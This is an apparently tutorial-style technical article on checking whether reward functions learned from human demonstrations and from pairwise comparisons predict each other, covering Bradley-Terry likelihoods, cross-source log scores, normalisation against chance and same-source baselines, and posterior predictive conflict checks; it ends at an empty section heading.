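# Checking whether rewards learned from demonstrations and rewards learned from comparisons predict each other

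## What are the two reward estimates, and why might they disagree?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from evidence they supply. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives a higher total score to behaviour the person considers better. Engineers use reward learning because such a rule is hard to write by hand for a task like driving or tidying a kitchen. The two most common kinds of evidence are demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, such as driving along a motorway. A comparison is a person's statement of which of two behaviours they were shown is better. Methods that use both usually assume that the same reward function produced the person's demonstrations and comparisons. This shared-reward assumption can be tested because, if it holds, a reward function fitted to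 one kind of evidence should predict the other.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says that she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words would confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her meals would just as confidently infer that she prefers cake. At least one of these programs has a bad model of Alice. She may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, in which case the first program interpreted her words too literally. Or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in weak moments, in which case the second program treated her lapses as her preference. Alice states a preference here rather than answering a comparison, but the same conflict could arise if someone showed her both plates and asked which she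 preferred.

### How reward turns into choices

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use four in their driving simulator: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading angle, and the smallest distance to another car. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a trajectory and w is a list of weights, one per feature, the reward is

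R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The program is given the features and learns only their weights. In a second example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice is booking a flight, and the features are its price and its length. She says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. At the example's toy prices, a one-hour flight for nine dollars scores −18 with the weights from her statement and −82 with the weights from her bookings.

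People are not perfectly consistent, so the link from reward to choice has to be a probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both kinds of evidence. The person picks from a choice set, the options that the model assumes were open to them, and the probability of each option rises exponentially with its reward. For a demonstration the choice set is every trajectory the person could have produced:

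P(ξ | w) = exp(β_D R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β_D R(ξ′)), with the sum over all ξ′ in the choice set.

For a comparison the choice set has two members, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(β_C R(A)) / [exp(β_C R(A)) + exp(β_C R(B))].

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person's choices fall short of the best option by a given average amount. The formula is the maximum-entropy distribution with that shortfall, meaning that it assumes no other pattern in the choices. A larger shortfall gives a lower β.

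Each source has its own coefficient, β_D for demonstrations and β_C for comparisons, because the two tasks can differ in difficulty. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, but answered comparisons almost optimally. In DemPref, the method of Bıyık and colleagues, the default β_D is 0.02, and the comparison formula has no coefficient, which is equivalent to β_C = 1. With these settings, a trajectory that is better by one unit of reward is 2.7 times as likely as its rival to be chosen in a comparison, but only 1.02 times as likely to be demonstrated.

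The choice set matters as much as the coefficient. It is explicit in a comparison, since the person saw both options, but implicit in a demonstration, where Jeon and colleagues warn that a model may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward as a result. The set enters through the denominator, which changes with w, so dropping the denominator as if it were a constant changes the model. The formula that Bıyık and colleagues print for the belief after demonstrations omits the denominator.

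There is also a version of the demonstration formula that works action by action. On a slippery floor nobody can pick a whole trajectory in advance, because chance decides part of what happens, and Ghosal and colleagues therefore model each action as a separate choice made in the state the person has reached:

P(ξ | w) is the product, over each state s and action a in ξ, of exp(β_D Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β_D Q(s, b)), where the sum is over all actions b.

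Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then carrying on well. Braking gives a driver no reward in itself, but braking before a bend has a high Q because it avoids a crash. Papers differ over what "carrying on well" means. Ghosal and colleagues let the later actions be noisy too, while *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes they are optimal. These remain the standard models, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair with a linear reward.

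### Joining the two sources

Bayes' rule turns these formulas into estimates of w. The program starts with a prior, p(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that those weights give to what the person did or said, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The outcome is the posterior. Using only the demonstrations gives one posterior, using only the comparisons gives another, and these are the two reward estimates. Using everything at once gives the joint posterior:

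p(w | demonstrations, comparisons) = p(w) × P(demonstrations | w) × P(comparisons | w) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible w.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that both depend on the same w and that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once w is known, one piece gives no further information about the next. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this requires people not to consider their earlier demonstrations when they give a new one. The independence assumption would also fail if someone recognised their own drive in a comparison and chose it out of loyalty. The program would then count the same evidence twice and place too much confidence in its estimate of w.

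The posterior can be computed even if either premise is false. The exponential formulas give every option a probability above zero, however poor the option is, so Z is above zero for any finite coefficients and rewards, and we can divide by it. We therefore get a posterior for Alice, just as we would for someone whose words and meals match. When the sources conflict because a model is wrong, every w makes at least one likelihood very low, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the result to be "garbage after normalization".

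A simple case from the same paper shows how multiplying the likelihoods can give a bad result. Suppose each source's likelihood is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one around its estimate, and the prior is flat. The product is a bell curve centred halfway between the two estimates, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whether the estimates coincide or lie far apart. For Alice's flights, the centre is −5 per dollar and −5 per hour.

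| Flight | Reward from her words (−1, −9) | Reward from her bookings (−9, −1) | Combined reward (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The combined reward selects the five-hour flight for two dollars, which neither source ranks first. That flight may be a decent compromise, but nothing in the calculation shows that it is, and the combined estimate of the weights is more certain than the estimate from either source alone. The conflict makes Z about 80 trillion times smaller than it would be if the two estimates coincided, but dividing by Z removes this sign of conflict from the posterior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the program fall back on a broader range of rewards in such a case, but detecting the conflict requires a check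 separate from the posterior.

### Noise and conflict

Two estimates can differ without contradicting each other if one is precise about a feature and the other is vague about it. This can happen because the data behind them bear on different features. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives information only about the rug, while a demonstration gives information about both the rug and the goal. The amount of data also matters. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the weights most when they allowed five pieces of feedback of each type, but comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited.

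Real disagreement has two possible causes, labelling noise and systematic conflict, which have different effects as data accumulate. Labelling noise consists of errors in choices that are unrelated to the options' features and average out over repeats. These errors are more common when two options have nearly equal rewards, but they do not favour any feature. If noise is the only cause, the two estimates settle on the same ranking of options, given enough data on the same features and the right coefficient for each data source. Systematic conflict is a difference between the data sources that depends on the options' features and does not shrink with more data. The estimates then settle on different rankings, and extra data only reduce the uncertainty in each one.

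As an example of noise, suppose Alice's true reward for toast is one unit higher than for cake, and β_C is 1. She will say "toast" 73% of the time. If someone asks her five times, cake gets the majority about one time in eight, and when that happens her answers seem to contradict a week of toast breakfasts. If someone asks her 101 times, the chance of a majority for cake is below one in a million.

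*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives an example that fits the definition of conflict. A person gives half weight to everything that is not immediate. An investment costs them 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later. Well in advance, both amounts count half, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person favours it. When the time comes to invest, the cost counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person does not invest. With a coefficient of 1 and an alternative worth 0, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the person favours investing 73% of the time when asked beforehand but invests only 27% of the time. Repeating the choices will not close this gap, because it comes from a feature of the option, the immediacy of its cost.

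However, a gap between two percentages does not prove a conflict. If β were 0.2 in one source and 1 in the other, the same preference, worth one unit of reward, would appear as 55% in the first and 73% in the second, no matter how much data was collected. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for two ways of measuring attitudes to risk. One asks people to choose between gambles, and the other asks them to name the value at which two gambles would be equally good. Under the paper's basic assumptions about noise, a person with a stable preference can have different probabilities under the two methods, but both must fall on the same side of one half. The 55% and 73% meet this condition, but the investor's 73% and 27% do not.

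The condition applies to one person at a time. For example, one person might pick the safer gamble with probability 0.9 under the first method and 0.6 under the second, while another picks it with probability 0.4 and 0.1. Each person favors the same gamble under both methods, but their average probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the favored gamble changes. Pooling demonstrations and comparisons from many people can therefore produce a reversal that none of them shows individually.

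### What people say and what people do

Comparisons record what people say and demonstrations record what they do, and neither can be assumed to show what people truly want. Economists long favoured what people do, and they call records of real choices revealed preference data. But Beshears and colleagues distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from those that represent the person's actual interests, and they list conditions under which the two differ, including passive choice. They report on four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after hire, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up for it, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. A reward fitted to either group's behaviour would reflect the default as much as any attitude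 to saving.

Answers about hypothetical choices, which economists call stated preference data, also have faults. The model in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses separate functions for stated and real choices, because people may misjudge the situation or misreport what they would do. It also allows for information that people learn only when they make the real decision. Someone can answer honestly in January and act differently in June because they have better information, without having been mistaken either time.

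Some researchers stipulate which part of a person holds the true preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will not refill it. They divide the guest into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones. They say openly that this is a perspective they have adopted, and no amount of data on chip-eating could establish it. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes the underlying problem for economics, which is that people's choices systematically violate the usual rules of consistency, so a theory of welfare can no longer infer what is good for a person directly from their behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can capture even one person's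 values outside narrow tasks. If it can't, there is no single true reward for either estimate to recover in those cases.

Agreement between the two sources does not show that either is correct. Some workers put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares, and Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers on average rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who believed this would probably buy the shares and also choose them in a comparison. The rewards learned from the two sources would then predict each other, but both would contain the same mistake about risk.

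## How do you score one source's reward on the other source's data?

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learned reward directly with the true one because they chose the true one. Bıyık and colleagues do this with an alignment score, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights drawn from the posterior. With real people, nobody knows the true weights. But we have both demonstrations and comparisons from the same person, so we can fit a reward to one and measure how much probability it gives to the other.

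### The procedure

The check runs in both directions:

1. Divide the demonstrations into a training part and a held-out part, and do the same with the comparisons.
2. Fit one posterior over the weights to the training demonstrations and another to the training comparisons.
3. Use the comparison posterior to compute the average log-likelihood of the held-out demonstrations, and the demonstration posterior to compute that of the held-out comparisons. These are the two cross-source scores.
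4. Score each posterior on the held-out part of its own source as well, for reference.

Each trajectory should be in either the training set or the held-out set, but not both. If the same clip appears in a training comparison and a held-out one, a flexible model can score well by memorizing the clip. When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for instance, divides its human comparisons into ten parts and uses each part once as the held-out set.

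The average log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the person made, averaged over the held-out choices and measured in nats. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of one would score zero, and any other model scores below zero. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, give two reasons for using the logarithm. It is "proper", which means that forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, and it is "local", which means that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. No other score has both properties, apart from rescaled versions of the logarithm.

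The demonstration formula in step 3 also requires a value for β_D, but comparisons determine only the product of β_C and the weights. The simplest choice is to use the same coefficient for both sources. The alternative is to refit β_D on the training demonstrations while keeping the comparison-based weights fixed. Computing the score both ways and comparing the results helps distinguish a difference in noise between the sources from a difference in preference.

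### Averaging over the posterior

A posterior covers many possible sets of weights, and it is tempting to score only the best one. The check should instead average the probability over the posterior, and take the logarithm afterwards. If w₁ to w_S are sets of weights drawn from the comparison posterior, the score on n held-out demonstrations is

(1/n) Σᵢ log [ (1/S) Σₛ P(ξᵢ | wₛ) ].

The plug-in score replaces the inner average with P(ξᵢ | ŵ), where ŵ is a single best estimate.

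The plug-in score and the posterior-average score can differ enormously when there is little data. Suppose a driver answers five comparisons between a fast and a slow drive, and picks the fast one each time. The reward that best fits these answers makes fast infinitely better than slow, so it gives a slow drive a probability of zero. A single slow drive in the held-out data then brings the plug-in score to minus infinity, and the check shows a total conflict based on only five answers. If every probability of choosing "fast" was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior average is 6/7 for fast and 1/7 for slow. For a driver who drives fast 73% of the time, that gives −0.638 nats per drive, which is better than guessing. The probabilities have to be averaged before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead would score a slow drive at −2.45 rather than the correct −1.95.

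*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) shows that, for blocks of yes-or-no outcomes, the plug-in forecast has a worse expected log score than the averaged one whenever the posterior has any spread. The difference in expected score equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. But the proof takes the expectation under the model's own forecast, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold when the sources conflict.

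Averaging over a finite number of posterior draws is least reliable when the sources disagree. If the held-out choice is very surprising, only a few rare draws give it a reasonable probability. Suppose 1% of the posterior gives a choice a probability of 0.5 and the rest gives it 0.0001. The correct score is −5.3. With 50 draws, there is a 60% chance that none comes from the 1%, and the computed score is then −9.2.

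Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that this error biases the log score downwards, by roughly the variance of the estimated probability divided by twice the square of the true probability. In their example with a normal distribution, the bias grows exponentially with the squared distance between the observation and the posterior mean. A cross-source check that uses too few draws can therefore exaggerate a conflict. As a remedy, Gustafsson and Villani compute log Z, where Z is the denominator in Bayes' rule, for the training and test data together and subtract log Z for the training data alone. But applying this calculation to a whole block of held-out demonstrations lets the model learn from the earlier ones before it predicts the later ones, which defeats the purpose of a cross-source check. The calculation therefore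 has to be done for one held-out choice at a time.

### Three reference scores

A cross-source score of −0.65 nats means little on its own. We need to know what guessing would score and what a model trained on the right kind of data would score. The chance score comes from a model that gives every option the same probability, which for two options is log 0.5, or −0.693. The same-source score comes from a model fitted to the training part of the source under test. The normalised score places the cross-source model between them:

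normalised score = (cross − chance) / (same-source − chance).

A score of one means that the other source's reward predicts the data as well as a reward fitted to the data's own source. Zero means it does no better than guessing, and a negative score means it does worse.

Suppose a driver drives fast on 73 of 100 trips and slowly on the rest. With enough data to ignore sampling error, a model fitted to the training drives predicts that 73% of the held-out drives are fast, and 73% of them are. The same-source score is then 0.73 × log 0.73 + 0.27 × log 0.27 = −0.583. When comparing drives, the driver prefers the fast one 27% of the time in case A and 55% of the time in case B. A reward fitted to the comparisons predicts those same percentages for the drives, so it scores 0.73 × log 0.27 + 0.27 × log 0.73 = −1.041 in case A and 0.73 × log 0.55 + 0.27 × log 0.45 = −0.652 in case B. The table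 also gives the scores for the opposite direction, in which a reward fitted to the drives predicts the comparisons.

| Case and test data | Chance | Same-source | Cross-source | Normalised | Normalised, β refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tested on drives | −0.693 | −0.583 | −1.041 | −3.2 | 0 |
| B, tested on drives | −0.693 | −0.583 | −0.652 | 0.37 | 1 |
| A, tested on comparisons | −0.693 | −0.583 | −1.041 | −3.2 | 0 |
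| B, tested on comparisons | −0.693 | −0.688 | −0.762 | −13.8 | 1 |

Refitting β alone fixes case B completely. The comparisons imply that fast is better by log(55/45), or 0.20 units of reward, while the drives imply 0.99, so multiplying the first number by about five gives the second. In case A the comparisons imply −0.99, which no positive multiplier can turn into 0.99. The best multiplier is zero, at which the reward has no effect and the model gives both options equal probability, so the score rises only to zero. A multiplier of minus one would fit perfectly, but it would mean that the driver deliberately chooses the worse option.

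The last row shows that the normalised score can mislead on its own. Case B has the most negative score in the table, even though it involves no reversal of preference. The reward learned from the drives predicts "fast" with 73% confidence, but the driver chooses "fast" in only 55% of the comparisons, and the log score penalises that overconfidence. The penalty is only 0.07 nats, but the driver's answers are so close to 50/50 that even the same-source model beats chance by just 0.005 nats, and dividing by such a small number inflates the normalised score. Anyone reporting a normalised score should also give the three scores behind it and the score after refitting.

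Small denominators are common with human data. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, guessing has a loss (the negative log score) of 0.69 nats per comparison. The loss is 0.62 for a model that assumes people judge a clip by its total reward, and 0.57 for one that assumes they judge it by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The better model beats chance by 0.12 nats, about the same margin as the same-source model has on the drives.

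With only two options, refitting β can remove any disagreement that leaves the same option ahead. It can remove less in real tasks, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. In the flight example, Alice's words and her bookings imply opposite ratios, so no multiplier turns one set of weights into the other. A formal test of scale can check whether the gap that remains after refitting is larger than sampling error would produce.

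Transport researchers have used a ratio of the same form for decades to test whether a model of how people travelled in one year predicts how they travel in another. *Review of evidence for temporal transferability of mode-destination models* (Fox and Hess, 2010) describes Koppelman and Wilmot's Transfer Index, which divides the transferred model's gain over a reference model by the gain of a model fitted locally. Badoe and Miller used 1964 data from Toronto to predict how people there travelled to work in 1986, and the index reached 0.894 for a model based mainly on travel times and costs. More detailed models had higher log-likelihoods but a lower index, and Fox and Hess suggest that the extra detail may have overfitted the 1964 data. A strict statistical test rejected the hypothesis of equal parameters for every model Badoe and Miller tried. Two sets of weights can therefore differ detectably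 even when one gives most of the other's predictive gain.

The Transfer Index cannot exceed one, because its local model is scored on the same data it was fitted to. The normalised score uses held-out data, so it can exceed one if, for example, the driver supplied a thousand comparisons and only ten drives. The same-source score is a practical yardstick, and in that case it may be well below the noise ceiling. The Transfer Index also usually has a different reference model. For choices between car, bus and train, transport researchers typically use one that predicts each option's overall market share. In the driving example, that model would predict 73% fast, exactly as the same-source model does, so the denominator would be zero. Fox and Hess point out that index values from different studies can be compared only if the reference model has the same specification, and this applies to the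 normalised score too.

### Scoring a demonstration takes a sum over all trajectories

Scoring a comparison requires only the rewards of the two trajectories shown. Scoring a demonstration also requires the normalising sum, the denominator of the demonstration formula, which has one term for every possible trajectory. In the driving example, the sum has only two terms because the driver has two options per trip. With five possible actions at each of 50 steps, it has about 10³⁵. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls estimating this sum the "main computational challenge" of learning rewards from demonstrations in large or continuous domains.

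The numbers are even larger for text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the language model Llama 3 chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 128,000. That allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Comparisons avoid the problem because the log-probability of every answer to a given question contains the same normalising term, which cancels when we subtract one answer's log-probability from another's.

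Testing only on comparisons does not avoid the sum, because fitting the demonstration-based reward requires it. The sum depends on the weights, so each draw from the posterior needs a new one. There are several ways to compute or approximate it, and each can distort the score.

**Planning.** If the task has a manageable number of states and the reward is a total of rewards for single steps, we can work backwards from the last step. For each state s, compute

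V(s) = log Σ exp(β_D r(s, a) + V(s′)),

where the sum is over the actions a, r(s, a) is the reward for one step, s′ is the state that follows, and V is zero after the last step. The value at the starting state is the logarithm of the normalising sum. With 1,000 states, five actions and 50 steps, this takes 250,000 terms instead of 10³⁵. When each action has a certain outcome, the result is exact. Errors enter if we have to chop a continuous road into a grid. The method also fails for features that don't add up over steps, such as the smallest distance to another car in the simulator of Bıyık and colleagues, unless the state keeps a record of the smallest distance so far.

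Scoring a demonstration action by action also avoids the sum over trajectories, but it changes the model. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes the resulting "label bias", in which a trajectory's probability depends on how many choice points it passes. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road with no junctions, or right onto a road that forks, and all three routes have equal reward. The trajectory formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action formula gives the left route one half and the other two a quarter each. The left route's log probability is therefore −1.10 under the trajectory formula and −0.69 under the action formula, so all the scores in a check should use the same formula.

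**Sampling.** When there are too many states for planning, we can estimate the sum by drawing trajectories from some other distribution, q, and averaging exp(β_D R(ξ)) / q(ξ) over the draws. Dividing by q corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with trajectories drawn from a control policy. If q rarely produces the trajectories with the highest rewards, the estimated sum will usually be too small, and the demonstration will look more probable than it is. This error therefore tends to hide a conflict, whereas too few posterior draws tend to exaggerate one. Missing half of the sum raises the score by 0.69 nats, about six times the gap between the same-source and chance scores in the driving example. In a cross-source check, a policy trained on the demonstrations may also cover the important trajectories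 for one reward and miss them for the other, so that the two scores have different errors.

A related shortcut fits a bell curve around the demonstration and uses the area under it in place of the sum. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) explains that this assumes the person improved their behaviour only locally. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left and passing on the right would have been equally good, the curve misses half the sum. The method suits a reward that peaks near the demonstration. The other source's reward may not peak there, in which case the bell curve fits poorly or does not exist.

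**A finite choice set.** The third option is to replace the full set of trajectories with a short list. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a limited number of feasible trajectories for each driver. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead treats a demonstration as better than every trajectory the learning agent has produced.

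The score then depends on the list of alternatives. With one demonstration and 99 alternatives, a uniform guess scores log(1/100), or about −4.6. If all 99 alternatives are crashes, almost any sensible reward will pick out the demonstration, and the normalised score will be close to one even if the sources conflict over speed. If the alternatives are near copies of the demonstration, every model will score close to chance and the denominator of the normalised score will shrink. All three reference scores should therefore use the same list. In Brown and colleagues' approach, the list also changes as the agent learns, so scores from different stages of training are not comparable. A poor score may also mean that the list doesn't match the options the demonstrator was choosing from.

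### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough

Testing a comparison-based reward only on more comparisons can be badly misleading, even though comparisons are much easier to score. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. A known true reward generated the answers, and the test comparisons used trajectories that did not appear in training. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

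| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, so the error barely affected the results on the test comparisons. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

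In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the bad behaviour than to the good, so the robots' training did not cause the bad behaviour. Higher accuracy also did not reliably mean better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added random noise to the answers, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the robots performed far worse.

A cross-source check can expose this kind of error. The robot trained on the true reward is in effect a good demonstrator. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave its behaviour an average total of 3.4, compared with 45.0 for the spinning. If the choice set held only two trajectories with these totals and β_D were 1, the demonstration would score about −41.6 nats, compared with −0.69 for guessing. But if we filled the choice set with trajectories like those in the training comparisons, the fast spinning would be missing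 and the reward might pass the check. The choice set should therefore include trajectories found by optimising the reward under test, which are most likely to reveal its mistakes.

This kind of failure can occur even when the person is consistent. In these experiments, the answers and the good behaviour came from the same true reward, and the conflict arose because the network had learned the wrong feature.

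## What do posterior predictive checks and other Bayesian conflict measures add?

A cross-source score can show that a reward predicts badly, but not how its predictions are wrong. For example, the score would fall if a driver followed other cars more closely than their comparisons imply, or if they kept the expected distance on average but varied more from drive to drive. A posterior predictive check can distinguish these cases by simulating behaviour from the fitted model and comparing a property of it, such as the average following distance, with the same property of the real behaviour.

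### Simulating one source from the other

Suppose we have 25 recorded drives from one person, along with a set of their comparisons. We can check the comparison-based reward against the drives in four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the comparison posterior.
2. Use the demonstration formula with those weights to simulate 25 drives, in the same traffic as the real ones.
3. Compute a statistic, here the average following distance over the 25 simulated drives.
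4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times and see where the real average falls among the simulated ones.

The p-value is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the observation. If the driver's real average is 22 metres and only five of the 2,000 simulated averages are 22 metres or shorter, the p-value is 5/2,000, or 0.0025. A p-value this low means that the real drives would be very surprising if the model were right.

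All 25 drives in a simulation must use the same weights, because they represent one person's driving. Suppose the posterior implies an average distance of 30 metres with a standard deviation of 2, and single drives vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 25 drives then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 10²/25) = 2.8 metres, so the real average of 22 metres is 2.8 standard deviations below the prediction. If we drew new weights for every drive, our uncertainty about the driver would partly average out. The standard deviation would shrink to 2.0 metres, and the same drives would appear 3.9 standard deviations below the prediction.

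For the reverse check, we draw weights from the demonstration posterior, simulate answers to the same pairs of drives that the person compared, and compute, for example, the share of answers that favour the longer following distance. Cosmologists, who fit one model of the universe to several kinds of measurement, also run checks in both directions. *KiDS-Legacy* (2025), an analysis of a telescope survey, uses a similar check to predict each part of the data from the other.

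### Choosing the statistic

The statistic we choose determines which differences we can detect. For example, two drivers, A and B, might both make comparisons that imply the 30-metre average described above.

| Statistic over 25 drives | Simulated drives | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average following distance | 30 m ± 2.8 m | 22 m | 30 m |
| Standard deviation between drives | 10 m ± 1.4 m | 10 m | 16 m |
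| Log score lost per drive | – | about 0.3 nats | about 0.3 nats |

The log score is about 0.3 nats per drive below the best possible for both drivers, so it can't distinguish them. The other two rows show that driver A keeps a shorter distance than predicted, while driver B's distance varies more than predicted. If the reward falls with the square of the deviation from 30 metres, the demonstration formula gives a bell curve whose variance is inversely proportional to β_D. Multiplying β_D by about 0.4 would then explain driver B's behaviour, but no value of β_D would move the curve's centre from 30 metres to 22, as driver A's behaviour requires.

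We can also compute a statistic separately for motorways and city streets, or for fast and slow traffic, to find where the sources disagree. Doux, Baxter and colleagues (2020) located a poor fit this way in *Dark Energy Survey internal consistency tests of the joint cosmological probes analysis*. Their p-value for the whole dataset was 0.046. About 1.5% of the measurements were unusually far from the simulations, and removing them raised the p-value to 0.10 with almost no effect on the estimates.

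Some statistics, including the commonly used chi-squared, can indicate a conflict where none exists. Chi-squared is the squared distance between the data and the prediction from a single posterior draw, in units of measurement noise. Doux and colleagues describe two experiments that measure the same pair of parameters. Experiment A measures their difference precisely and their sum poorly, while experiment B does the opposite. Both record exactly the true values, yet when we use A's posterior to predict B's data, the p-value is about 0.07, and more extreme versions of the example can make it arbitrarily small. This happens because A's posterior draws have widely scattered sums, so B's precise measurement is far from most of them. If we instead compare B's measured sum with the whole range of simulated sums, it lies exactly in the middle.

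The same could happen with rewards if comparisons determined the difference between two weights and demonstrations determined their sum. A statistic computed from the behaviour alone, such as average following distance, avoids the problem in this simple example, but not in every model. Doux, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, use the share of the predictive distribution that is less probable than the observed data to measure conflict. In simulated surveys, this measure still sometimes indicated conflict between consistent sources when they constrained different combinations of parameters.

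They also found the opposite error, in which a flexible model can hide a conflict by shifting its nuisance parameters, which are part of the model but not what anyone wants to measure. In reward learning, β_D is one such parameter. Suppose the reward rises steadily with following distance, up to the longest distance in the choice set. Lowering β_D then shortens the predicted average distance, so refitting it could make driver A pass the check.

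### Using the data once

The ordinary posterior predictive check is too lenient because it compares a model's simulations with the same data the model was fitted to. Suppose 73 of a person's 100 drives are fast, and we estimate their probability of driving fast from those drives. The simulations will centre on about 73 fast drives, just as they would have centred on about 40 if the real number had been 40, so the number of fast drives can never fail this check.

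A calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases when the model is right. The ordinary posterior predictive check is conservative, meaning its p-values fall below 0.05 less often than that, so it misses real faults. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) points out that more data does not necessarily fix this. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists three remedies: calibrating the p-value with simulations, removing the statistic's information from the posterior, and testing on held-out data. The held-out version is calibrated under standard conditions, according to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026).

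A cross-source check avoids the double use because the comparisons determine the simulations and the demonstrations supply the observed value. Yang and colleagues expect the p-value to be proper in most cases where the two come from separate sources. If we refit β_D on demonstrations, however, we have to test on different ones.

A held-out check within each source is worth running first. If the reward learned from comparisons cannot reproduce the person's held-out comparisons, the model of how they answer comparisons is already in doubt, so a failure on their demonstrations would be weak evidence against the shared-reward assumption.

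### What happens with little data

Suppose someone drives fast on 73 of 100 trips but usually prefers the slow drive in comparisons. We assume the trips and comparisons are equally noisy, so a person with one reward would choose "fast" with the same probability in each. We also assume every value of this probability is equally plausible before we see any data. If k of n comparisons favour fast, the predicted share of fast drives is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

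| Comparisons favouring fast | Predicted fast drives in 100 | Distance from the observed 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 100 | 27 ± 6 | 7.3 standard deviations |
| 3 of 10 | 33 ± 14 | 2.9 standard deviations |
| 1 of 3 | 40 ± 20 | 1.6 standard deviations |

With 100 comparisons, the conflict is clear. With three comparisons, about 7% of the simulated sets contain 73 or more fast drives, so the check gives little evidence of conflict. Recording more drives would barely help then, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the comparisons. Even a million recorded trips, 73% of them fast, would raise the distance only from 1.61 to 1.65 standard deviations.

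Reversing the check doesn't help either, because a model fitted to the 100 drives gives a 19% chance that at most one of three comparisons will favour fast. A pass in either direction may therefore mean only that one source has too little data to reveal a conflict.

### The conflict p-value

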